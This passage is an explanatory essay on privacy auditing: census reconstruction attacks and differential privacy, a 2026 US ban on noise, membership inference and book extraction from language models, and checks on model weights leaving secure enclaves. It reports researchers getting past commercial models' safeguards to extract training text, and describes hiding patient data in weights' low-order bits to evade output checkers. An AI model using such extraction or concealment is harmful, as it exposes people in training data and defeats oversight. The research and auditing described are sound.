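Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected in 2022 that the experiment had no control group. They simulated an attacker who assigned ages and sexes at random and gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block. About 41 percent of these invented people matched a real resident, not far below the 46 percent in the Bureau's experiment. An attacker outside the Bureau also could not have known which of the 138 million suggested identities were among the 52 million correct ones.

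This was a serious criticism of the headline figures. In a block where nearly everyone is white, guessing "white" is usually right and reveals very little. In 2023, John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and colleagues answered with a more demanding analysis. They reported that an attacker using only published tables could reconstruct every resident's record perfectly, and verify it, in 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95 percent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million especially exposed people, who differed from the most common answer on their block. Ruggles and Van Riper's guesser would have got these people wrong. This is much better evidence of a real leak, though it concerns about 1 percent of the population rather than 17 percent.

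By then the Bureau had switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census, adding random noise to almost all figures below the state level while keeping each state's total population exact. An attacker who solves the equations gets answers that are wrong by unknown amounts, and even a skilled new attack cannot undo the noise.

The guarantee was far looser than the one in the sepsis example, however. For the records of people in the first detailed release, which states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set ε at 17.14. One person's data could then make an outcome about 28 million times as likely, rather than 2.72 times. In the worst case, that is hardly a limit. The Bureau divided the total ε among many tables, so any single table reveals much less. Still, an auditor who knows only that the census uses differential privacy learns little without the value of ε. Many data users complained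 instead that the noise made figures for small places unreliable.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The users' complaint eventually prevailed. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product they publish (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The agencies must now prefer coarsening (rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories). They may suppress figures (leave them out) only as a last resort.

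The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as well as differential privacy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Published 2020 census tables stay as they are. The Bureau presents the order as putting accuracy first, but accepts that it may have to publish less about small areas and small groups.

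Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the Census Bureau's acting director told a statistics conference in August that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed. The acting director said the law forbids publishing anything that would permit re-identification, including by reconstruction. The Bureau's leaders also pointed out that the last voting-district file without added noise dates from 1980 and had much less detail. Two days later the Bureau indefinitely delayed new results from the American Community Survey, its largest household survey.

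The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticizes the order for taking effect immediately, without public comment, and for overriding the agencies' technical judgement. The privacy researcher Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that removing a tool does not remove the trade-off between privacy and detail. The reconstruction supports that argument, because exact tables give an attacker exact equations, and the Bureau can then defend itself only by publishing fewer or coarser tables. Suppressing figures also takes care. If a table leaves out one town but prints the county total, anyone can recover the missing figure by subtraction unless the Bureau hides a second town as well.

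The ban does not apply to the economist's project, because the Bureau does not count an outside researcher's article as its own publication. She may still use noise if she prints a disclaimer. The 2023 handbook required noise for most results about areas with fewer people than the smallest state, and only about 4 percent of counties have at least that many people. Jarosz and colleagues expect that as public files lose detail, more researchers will have to apply to the enclaves, and they report concerns about cost and capacity. Privacy would then depend more on the researchers in supervised rooms and the officers who review their results.

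### Pooled records and trained models

Federal policy has moved towards pooling records across agencies. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which requires agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing them between agencies. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it does not by itself override Title 13 or CIPSEA. The 2026 noise order exempts data that the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics already share under existing laws, but it does not create new sharing powers.

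Pooling affects an auditor even if the statistical agencies keep every promise, because "statistical use only" covers only their own copy of the data. Much of the Bureau's earnings data comes from tax and unemployment-insurance records that other agencies collected for their own work. Title 13 protects the Bureau's copy, but the original stays with the agency that collected it, under that agency's rules. An official who wanted someone's address for an investigation would not need to ask the Bureau.

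Access for outside researchers has narrowed in places. The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency for education data, is not accepting new applications and has paused its review of existing ones, according to a June 2026 notice in NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026).

The Bureau's rules do not make clear whether an approved researcher could train an AI model on its records and take the model away. The centres provide Python, a programming language widely used for machine learning, so she could probably train a modest model inside an enclave as part of an approved analysis. It is less clear whether she could take the weights out, because the handbook counts coefficients, test statistics and sample sizes as estimates but does not settle whether a weight is one. If it is, a model with a million weights would have 200 times the limit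 of 5,000 estimates, and would need the records of 30 million people to meet the ratio of 30 to one. The request would then go to a board rather than be refused automatically, but the board's rules suit regression tables, and officers have no practical way to check millions of weights by hand.

Even weights that revealed nothing about the people in the data would not fit the legal purpose well. The economist's regression estimates how commuting affects new parents in general, whereas a predictive model, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, is meant to produce information about a particular person. An employer could enter an applicant's age, address and number of children and get back the chance that she will leave within a year. Title 13 would have governed every step of the training, but the resulting model would be a tool for the kind of decision about an identifiable person that a statistical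 purpose excludes.

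## What can be extracted from a trained model, and what that proves about its training data

Anyone who can run a model can test it for traces of particular records. Researchers call these tests attacks because a thief could use them to extract confidential data, but an auditor can also use them to gather evidence. Suppose the company that borrowed the hospital's records had secretly trained a second model to write patient histories, and somebody got it to reproduce the chart of the woman with the rare blood disorder. That would be a serious leak, but also the best evidence she could hope for that the company had broken its promise.

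### Whole books from language models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested membership inference on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using hospital discharge records among other data, and found that such models could reveal who was in their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early large language model, some containing names and phone numbers. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got past ChatGPT's safeguards and extracted training text from it too, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters.

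By 2025 researchers could recover whole books from trained models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have trained on. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book.

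That probability is the product of the probabilities of the passage's 50 tokens, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce the passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 percent.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but the amount varied so much between books that an average over the whole collection is a poor guide to any one of them. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 91 percent of the text lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries, and 43 percent in passages it would reproduce at least half the time.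 Given only the opening words of the first chapter, the model could generate a nearly perfect copy of the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, only 0.38 percent of the text lay in passages the model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries.

Commercial models are harder to test, because outsiders can only send them prompts and the developers try to block copying. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report tests on four of them from August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* book they recovered:

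| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to get past safeguards | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the models by risk. Most of the team's other attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 percent of the text.

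### What success and failure prove

A model that reproduces a long, unusual passage has almost certainly trained on it. Cooper and colleagues checked this by running their test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. In the example they report in detail, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of 10⁻¹³ percent, a trillionth of their threshold. Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel from July 2025 on their four models, and none continued even its opening.

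In these checks, Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages contain famous text found all over the internet, such as verses from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction therefore shows an auditor that a model trained on certain words, but not which copy of them it trained on. If a patient's discharge letter is in both the hospital's files and her family doctor's, a model that reproduces it could have learned it from either.

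A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, yet the test recovers almost none of the novel, so its author would have had no case if he had relied on extraction alone. GPT-4.1 reached the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its 4 percent result doesn't show that it had memorised only that chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal leaves open what else is in the weights.

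Since most training text cannot be extracted, an auditor may have to settle for membership inference. In its largest trial, reported in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 language models, with up to a billion weights each, on random halves of a large collection of web text. They could then compare how models trained on a given text behaved with how the others did, and judge which group a new model resembled.

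The test's score was its AUC, the chance that it rates a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. Tests that need less compute, which are all that an outsider could run on a large commercial model, should do no better.

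Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data, 713 actually were, compared with about 500 expected from picking at random. But Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 in practice, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A test can therefore detect signs that a model was trained on a text even when nobody could realistically extract that text from the model.

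### What makes a model memorise

Repetition has the clearest effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Text can also repeat because people copy it. Quotations and reviews of *Harry Potter* are common online, which is probably one reason Llama memorised it and not *Sandman Slim*.

When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, they found training texts more easily in the larger models. But developers normally give larger models more data, and the pattern did not hold when the amount of data was scaled to model size. The AUC was then 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion.

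Unusual records are easier to detect, as the chart of the woman with the rare disorder would be. Texts with more rare words were easier to detect, as were longer texts and those used late in training. Patients with long histories would therefore also be at more risk.

### Models trained on patient records

Testing a medical model for memorisation is harder than testing one trained on novels, because the medical model may correctly guess a fact about a patient from general medical knowledge. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, when they tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. They gave the model part of a patient's record, with anything directly about a sensitive condition removed, and checked whether it still predicted the condition.

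The model did little better than guessing when given only basic facts such as age and sex, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. When it was given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, the AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. An attacker who already knows a lot about someone can therefore learn more, but not necessarily because the model memorized that person's record. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, 31 percent of its continuations predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little other information. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further checks, although repeated falls might also lead a doctor to suspect alcohol abuse.

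To distinguish memorization from general medical knowledge, an audit has to compare patients the model trained on with similar patients it has never seen. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. Given most of the first 400 tokens of a patient's history, the model predicted the next 100 tokens 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients in its training data. For patients with depression, they also prompted the model with just enough history to identify each patient, without mentioning the depression. At its best stage of training, the model predicted depression in 16.4 percent of continuations for training patients and 16.8 percent for unseen patients. This shows no sign of a leak, but the test could have missed one because the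 prompts were short and the diagnosis often came much later in the record.

In their most informative test, they added a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history before training a second model. Medical knowledge doesn't help to predict such a label, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised something about the patient. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they deliberately overtrained another model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

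Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*. They studied programs that learn from intensive-care records and then produce artificial patient records, which a hospital could share in place of real ones. The attacker saw only the artificial records, in some cases with real records from other patients for comparison. Once a program had trained on more than about 500 samples, none of the attacks did better than chance at identifying whose records were in the training data. The researchers conclude that such artificial data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can verify.

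That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. Two of the attacks worked badly even when the team gave them the real training data instead of the artificial patients, so their failure is weak evidence of privacy. The attackers also had no access to the weights, and Zhumagambetov and colleagues themselves expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve. Stibbe and colleagues tested a different kind of model more directly and found a faint trace of the training data after training on over 400 times as many patients. A hospital that wants to require attack tests before releasing a model would have to run them on that model.

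### A test with a 1 percent error rate

Suppose the hospital suspects that an engineer at the company copied some of the 500,000 records it had not lent. The auditor has a membership test that flags 10 percent of the records a model trained on and 1 percent of those it did not. Suppose also that the engineer did copy 2,000 records and train on them. The auditor runs the test on all 500,000:

- Of the 2,000 records used, the test flags 200.
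- Of the 498,000 records not used, it flags 4,980.

Only 200 of the 5,180 flagged patients, or about 4 percent, were in the training data. If a flagged patient took her result to court, the company could correctly reply that it was probably a false alarm. The same problem affects the 713 correct answers out of 1,000 in the trial by Hayes and colleagues. Half of their candidates were training texts. If only one in 250 had been, the share of correct answers would have been far lower.

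The total number of flags is more informative. If the company had used none of the records, the auditor would expect 5,000 flags, and the total would typically vary by only about 70 if the errors were independent. An excess of 180 would therefore look suspicious, but only if the false-positive rate were exactly 1 percent. At a rate of 1.036 percent, the auditor would expect 5,180 flags even if the company had used none of the records.

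### Why the error rate is usually unknown

The false-positive rate of a membership inference test for a patient's record is the chance that the test would flag the record if the developer had trained the same model without it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. An auditor would have to retrain the model many times without the record, but outsiders do not know what else was in the training data, and even one training run of a large model costs too much.

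Researchers have tried to estimate a test's false-positive rate using records that were certainly not in the training data. A newspaper might test a model on articles it published after the model was trained and count how many the test flags. But those articles discuss later events, so a model may perform differently on them than on older ones, whether or not it trained on either. A more basic problem is that a test can be reliable on every other record and still fail on the one in dispute. Suppose a test flags records that a model predicts well. If half of all possible models would predict the disputed record well without having trained on it, and no model predicts any other unseen record well, the false-positive rate would be zero on the other records and 50 percent on the disputed one.

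Comparing a published text with versions its author never published does not help show that a model trained on it. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that has never trained on her books will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it has trained on the encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages that followed their publication.

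Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag records that merely resemble one in the training data. The record of a patient with a common illness resembles many others. Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court, where the accused company could discredit it by showing how often it is wrong about close neighbours of the real training records.

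Zhang and colleagues' argument is weaker for a small model. An auditor who had the company's data and code could retrain a sepsis predictor hundreds of times with and without one patient, and Zhang and colleagues accept that membership tests are sound when the tester controls the training. But the auditor would have to trust the company about what else was in the data, and would be testing only the model the company had already declared.

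### Planting markers before the data leaves

Zhang and colleagues propose a better solution for data owners who plan ahead. Before handing over the data, the owner picks a marker at random from a large set of equally likely ones and hides it in the data. Later, the owner ranks every possible marker by the probability the model assigns it. If the model never trained on the data, the ranking doesn't depend on which marker the owner picked, so the chance that the real marker is among the top k out of N is at most k/N. With a billion possible nine-digit codes, the real one would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. The owner can calculate this probability without retraining a model.

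A sepsis predictor outputs a risk rather than text, but the hospital could adapt the idea. It could add 20 invented patients with odd charts to the 40,000 real ones and label each invented patient as septic or not by coin toss. A model that had never trained on them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels.

The hospital could also randomise which real records it lends. If it had 80,000 suitable records and lent a random half, a model trained on other data should do no better on the lent half than on the rest. This makes even a very weak signal useful. The AUC of 0.549 that Stibbe and colleagues measured reveals almost nothing about any one patient, but its 95 percent confidence interval over 228,508 patients was 0.547 to 0.551, so chance cannot explain it. With a random draw, a hospital could prove that a model had trained on its data even if the model revealed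 almost nothing about individual patients.

The hospital has to set up these methods before it lends the data. A developer who notices 20 strange patient records can delete them, and one who trains with strong differential privacy will leave little trace of any marker. If the hospital does find its marker in an insurer's model, it knows that somebody trained on the lent data, or perhaps fine-tuned weights that already contained the marker. It does not know who did so or for what purpose.

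### Reading the training data under a court order

An auditor could avoid this guesswork by looking at the training data, and some authors have won the right to do so. Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other writers sued OpenAI for training on their books without permission. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on how the writers' representatives could search the company's training data for their works, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California then adopted the agreement as an order. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party see this data.

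The inspection was to take place in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no network connection. According to TechStory, everyone involved also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody could bring a phone, computer or camera. The inspectors could take notes on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy any training data into them. At the end of each day, OpenAI's staff supervised the transfer of the notes to another device. The Census Bureau's research centres have much the same rules, except that here they restrict the auditor.

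Other courts have ruled similarly. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order that required another AI developer to produce its training data and the parties to file a security plan under seal.

An inspector who finds a book in the company's files has direct evidence that the company held a copy in its training data, even if no model ever reproduces a line of it. Such a search would have found *Sandman Slim*, where extraction failed. Not finding a book is weaker evidence that it was absent, because the inspector sees only what the company produces. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that the disclosure was complete. It describes the second as very difficult for anyone who does not already know what to look for.

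The files also do not show what people did with the finished model. For that evidence, the parties in a New York case against OpenAI fought separately over ChatGPT's output logs, and the court issued a preservation order in May 2025 (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). The sepsis patient would need grounds for a lawsuit before she could ask for an inspection. Under rules like OpenAI's, her experts could not freely tell other patients what they had found, and they would still need a record of the training run to link the files to the weights.

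## Checking a trained model before it leaves a secure enclave

Membership tests work best for someone who holds the training data, as the staff of a secure enclave do. They know which records a model trained on, and they can test it before anyone outside has a copy. Suppose the hospital had put its records in an enclave instead of lending them out, and the company's researchers had trained the sepsis model there. When the researchers ask to take the weights out, the staff have to decide whether to allow it.

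### Why rules for tables fail on weights

Output checkers usually let regression coefficients through because subtraction does not expose anyone in them. Subtraction does not expose anyone in a trained model's weights either, but Ritchie and colleagues explain why this does not show that the weights are safe. A very large statistical model has a hundred or so coefficients, while a trained model may have millions of weights in a file that people cannot read. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that a checker who sees nothing revealing in such a file still has no reason to think it safe.

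Some model files contain patients' records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts sepsis by finding, say, the five past patients most like the new one and counting how many of them developed it, so its file has to include past patients' charts. A support vector machine draws a boundary between septic and other patients, and stores the charts that lie closest to it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, researchers may not know that they cannot release such a file, and checkers cannot always tell the records from the rest of the model.

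A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether their lactate is above 4, until each reaches an end point called a leaf. A leaf that covers just two patients, both of whom developed sepsis, is equivalent to a table cell with a count of two, which an output checker would refuse. A large model can have thousands of these leaves, and nobody has settled whether any one of them matters.

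A dishonest researcher can also hide data in a model's weights. Suppose a model has 10 million weights, each stored in 32 bits. Overwriting the last 8 bits of every weight would hardly change the predictions and would make room for 10 megabytes of data. That is 250 bytes for each of 40,000 patients, enough for an age, a postcode and a list of diagnoses. Ritchie and colleagues consider hiding data this way a real threat for models, though not for ordinary statistics, and say that enclave managers have no clear way to check for it.

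A mistake also cannot be corrected by recalling the weights once somebody has copied them, and attackers can then try every new method on them for years.

### Which models leak

Until recently, British enclaves had little guidance on assessing trained models. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with twenty enclaves that found no guidelines, mature procedures or tools for the task. To address this, the team behind GRAIMATTER, a publicly funded project, trained models, attacked them and published the results in September 2022 as DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models*.

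Under the recommendations, models that contain training records, such as nearest-neighbour models, are generally unfit for release. Models with enough weights to memorise records, such as deep neural networks, need extra protection, for example differential privacy or training on already aggregated data. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of many smaller models, also need special treatment.

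The type of model only partly determines how much it leaks about its training data, because the settings matter too. Brännvall and colleagues report that in the GRAIMATTER experiments, many settings that looked safe on one dataset were "highly unsafe for others". Staff can therefore learn that certain choices usually produce a leaky model, but they cannot know in advance that a choice is safe. A check before training can be enough to justify a refusal, but justifying a release requires testing the finished model with attacks.

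### The sepsis model from proposal to release

Several of the GRAIMATTER researchers later worked on a fuller procedure, RELEASE-AI, which they presented in *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025). *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, describes six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. The procedure's 28 statements each assign a task to someone, such as the researcher or the output checker, and mark it as something they must, should or could do. RELEASE-AI also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Together, RELEASE-AI and the GRAIMATTER recommendations would handle the sepsis model roughly as follows.

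The company says in its proposal that it wants to take the weights out and what kind of model it plans to build, because it might have to start again if it waited until the model was finished. The hospital and its ethics committee consider whether the weights could count as personal data, in which case the company may need a data-sharing agreement. If the enclave has 50,000 suitable records, the staff pick 10,000 at random to use later for comparison and never show them to the company.

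During training, researchers can use SACRO-ML, a free software package that grew out of the British work. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes how it adds checks to common model-building tools. The enclave sets limits, for example that every leaf of a decision tree must cover at least ten patients, and the software warns a researcher who breaks them. If she trains with a forbidden setting and then changes the recorded value without retraining, the package detects the change. For neural networks, it can switch on differential privacy automatically. She can also run the attacks herself before she asks for release.

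When she does ask, the staff store a snapshot of the software that produced the model, so that an auditor can reproduce it. They may start with a crude check that the model file is far smaller than the training data. If each chart takes up 5 kilobytes, the 40,000 charts come to 200 megabytes, and a 2-megabyte model cannot contain them all, though it could still contain 400 of them.

Then they attack the model. In a membership test, they compare how it behaves on the 40,000 patients it was trained on with how it behaves on the 10,000 held out of training. Because they chose the 10,000 at random, the two groups differ only by chance, which avoids the problem outsiders face when comparing old newspaper articles with new ones. In an attribute test, they pretend to know most of a patient's chart and use the model to fill in a missing entry, such as HIV status. SACRO-ML also has a "worst-case"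 attack, in which a second program learns to recognise training patients from examples where the answer is known. Few thieves would have such examples, so this attack can overstate the risk.

If the tests find that the model exposes too much, the staff can ask for a new model trained with stricter settings, or keep the weights inside and let outsiders send queries. They shouldn't simply delete the most exposed patients' records and retrain. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Records that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left.

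If the model passes, the company gets the weights under a licence, and the hospital records the release in a public register. This process takes expert time, and DARE UK recommends that enclaves charge for it. The process is feasible mainly because, as Ritchie and colleagues note, a researcher may produce hundreds of regressions but seldom asks to release more than one finished model.

The procedure exists to protect privacy, but it also produces evidence about which data the run used. The company could not import data without permission, and an auditor can rerun the stored software on the stored records. This evidence is incomplete if the company fine-tuned weights from outside the enclave, because those weights carry the effects of data that was never in the enclave.

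Finland relies more on the applicant's own account. Findata, the authority that gives researchers access to the country's health and social records, has a 28-question form for anyone who wants to export a model. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the questions cover the model, its training data, performance, privacy protections and intended use, and include whether anyone has tested its resistance to attacks. Findata then makes its own risk-based assessment. Asking about intended use is helpful because testing the model with attacks can't reveal it, but once the weights have left the enclave, the applicant's answer is only a promise.

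### With and without one person's data

All these checks need a standard for how much leakage is too much. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published a draft for consultation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** it contains no combination of details that is unique to one person.
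- **No Linkage:** nobody can match it with other information about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use it to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data that fails one of these may still turn out to be anonymous after further analysis. The chance of identifying someone does not have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant for every person in the data. The sepsis model fails if it exposes even one of its 40,000 patients.

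The third criterion matters most for models, which the EDPB treats as data condensed into correlations. A correct guess about a patient does not count against a model if it is based on general medical knowledge. The guidelines therefore propose comparing two models, A(D) and A(D′), where A is the process that turns data into a model, D is the original data, and D′ is the same data without one person's records. If someone can draw a conclusion about that person from A(D) but not from A(D′), the conclusion relies on that person's records.

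Suppose an attacker has the chart of the woman with the rare blood disorder from the day before she developed sepsis, and enters it into the model. If a model trained with her records puts her risk at 94 percent and one trained without them puts it at 30 percent, the first model reveals information from her records. For a man with ordinary pneumonia, both models might put the risk at 60 percent, so whatever the attacker learns about him comes from other patients' records.

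Two models trained on the same data differ slightly because training involves chance, so a tester needs many models trained with and without a given patient's data. Retraining 20 times without each of 40,000 patients would take 800,000 runs. The best-known membership attacks avoid this by training each model on a random half of the data, as Hayes and colleagues did. With 100 such models, each patient's data is used in about 50, so the same models can be used to test every patient. Testing with the 10,000 records set aside takes even less computation, but it compares patients only as groups.

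The guidelines require the hospital to document its tests, but they do not specify how to design a test or how much assurance a result provides. They do not mention differential privacy.

### A test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand

Brännvall and colleagues, most of whom work at the Swedish research institute RISE, argued in their October 2026 reply to the consultation that a failed attack can mean either that the model is safe or that the attack was too weak to find the leak. They want testers to treat an attack like a measuring instrument and establish beforehand how small a leak it can detect, whether it overestimates or underestimates leakage, and how uncertain its results are.

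In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and an assessor runs it on 1,000 training records. If the model leaks nothing, he should still expect one flag, and he would see three or more in 8.0 percent of such tests and four or more in 1.9 percent. Under the common rule that a result must have less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, he can report a leak only if he sees at least four flags.

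The number of patients the model could expose without his noticing depends on what share of exposed records the test catches. If it catches all of them, about seven in the thousand have to leak before he has a 95 percent chance of seeing four flags. If it catches half, about 14 have to leak, and if it catches a tenth, 68. He does not know which of these applies unless someone has tried the test on models with known leaks.

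A bigger test does not solve the problem. With 100,000 records, the smallest share of exposed patients that the assessor can detect falls from 0.67 percent to 0.036 percent, but the number of people in that share rises from seven to 36. The European standard is based on the number of people. A hospital could therefore run a large and careful test, truthfully report that it found nothing, and still be unable to say that every patient is safe.

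An average success rate can hide the patients at greatest risk. In one case that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack identified 4 percent of all training records while wrongly flagging one in a thousand records not used in training. For the most exposed record, it succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. Results also depend on the effort put into the attack. In a study by Brännvall, an attack found 12.9 percent of the training records with 64 comparison models, but one version of it found only 2.7 percent with eight. An assessor who had the resources for only eight might have passed the model.

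Researchers can measure what a test detects by planting artificial records in the training data and counting how many the test finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that none can be found. Brännvall and colleagues compare this with food rules, under which laboratories may screen for drug residues only with a validated method that wrongly passes at most 5 percent of bad samples. They also think that whoever tests a model should be independent of whoever decides whether to release it.

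The comparison with food has a weakness, which its proponents discuss. A laboratory knows how much of a drug is in its reference sample, and the next sample will behave much like it. The GRAIMATTER experiments suggest that models are less predictable, since settings safe on one dataset led to leaks on another. Validation would still show which tests are useless and stop a hospital from presenting a weak test as proof.

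### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

Attack tests are one of three kinds of evidence that Brännvall and colleagues distinguish. For the sepsis model, they would look like this:

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Training with differential privacy | An upper limit on leakage, whatever the attack | Costs accuracy, and a loose limit means little |
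| Empirical | A membership test | A lower limit: the model leaks at least this much | A better attack may find more |
| Indirect | Records of how the company trained the model | Reasons to expect a high or low risk | Measures nothing |

Formal evidence suits weights best, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But its value depends on details that a hospital could easily overlook. Suppose the company reports ε = 0.5 for each record, and one patient has 12 records, one for each admission. The guarantee for her is then only ε = 6, so her data could make an outcome up to about 403 times as likely, instead of 1.65 times. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are small enough.

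An attack can complement a loose guarantee about leakage. If the guarantee allows a lot of leakage and a strong, validated attack finds hardly any, the actual leakage is somewhere between the two. If the attack finds more than the guarantee permits, there is a mistake in the software or the mathematics.

The most useful indirect sign of a leak is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new patients. Say the sepsis model is right about 95 percent of the patients it trained on and 80 percent of others. An attacker who guesses that it trained on every patient it gets right will correctly flag 95 percent of the training patients and wrongly flag 80 percent of the rest, an advantage of 15 percentage points, equal to the gap. A large gap is therefore proof of a leak, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, since the model may still have memorised a few unusual charts.

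More training data also lowers the risk, but a Finnish and Japanese study summarised in FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) found that eliminating the risk this way would take impractically large datasets.

Indirect evidence may be enough to release a regression with five coefficients and several thousand patients. Brännvall and colleagues don't settle that question, but they suggest starting with the least demanding checks and testing more rigorously where those raise doubts. That seems sensible for small models, but a model with millions of weights should not be released on good paperwork alone.

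### Releasing the weights or answering queries

The hospital could also keep the sepsis model on its own computers and let other hospitals send it charts. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes a British framework that includes this kind of secure hosting. CNIL (2026) also allows a developer whose model is not anonymous to put it inside a protective system, as long as the developer then tests that system by attacking it.

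Offering a query service instead of releasing the weights does less to prevent membership inference than one might expect, because the best-established attacks use only a model's answers. But the hospital can control who queries the model, how often, and how much detail they get back, and it can tighten these limits or shut the service down if a stronger attack appears. Anyone with a copy of released weights can query the model without limit and inspect its internals, and some attacks have reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a model's weights.

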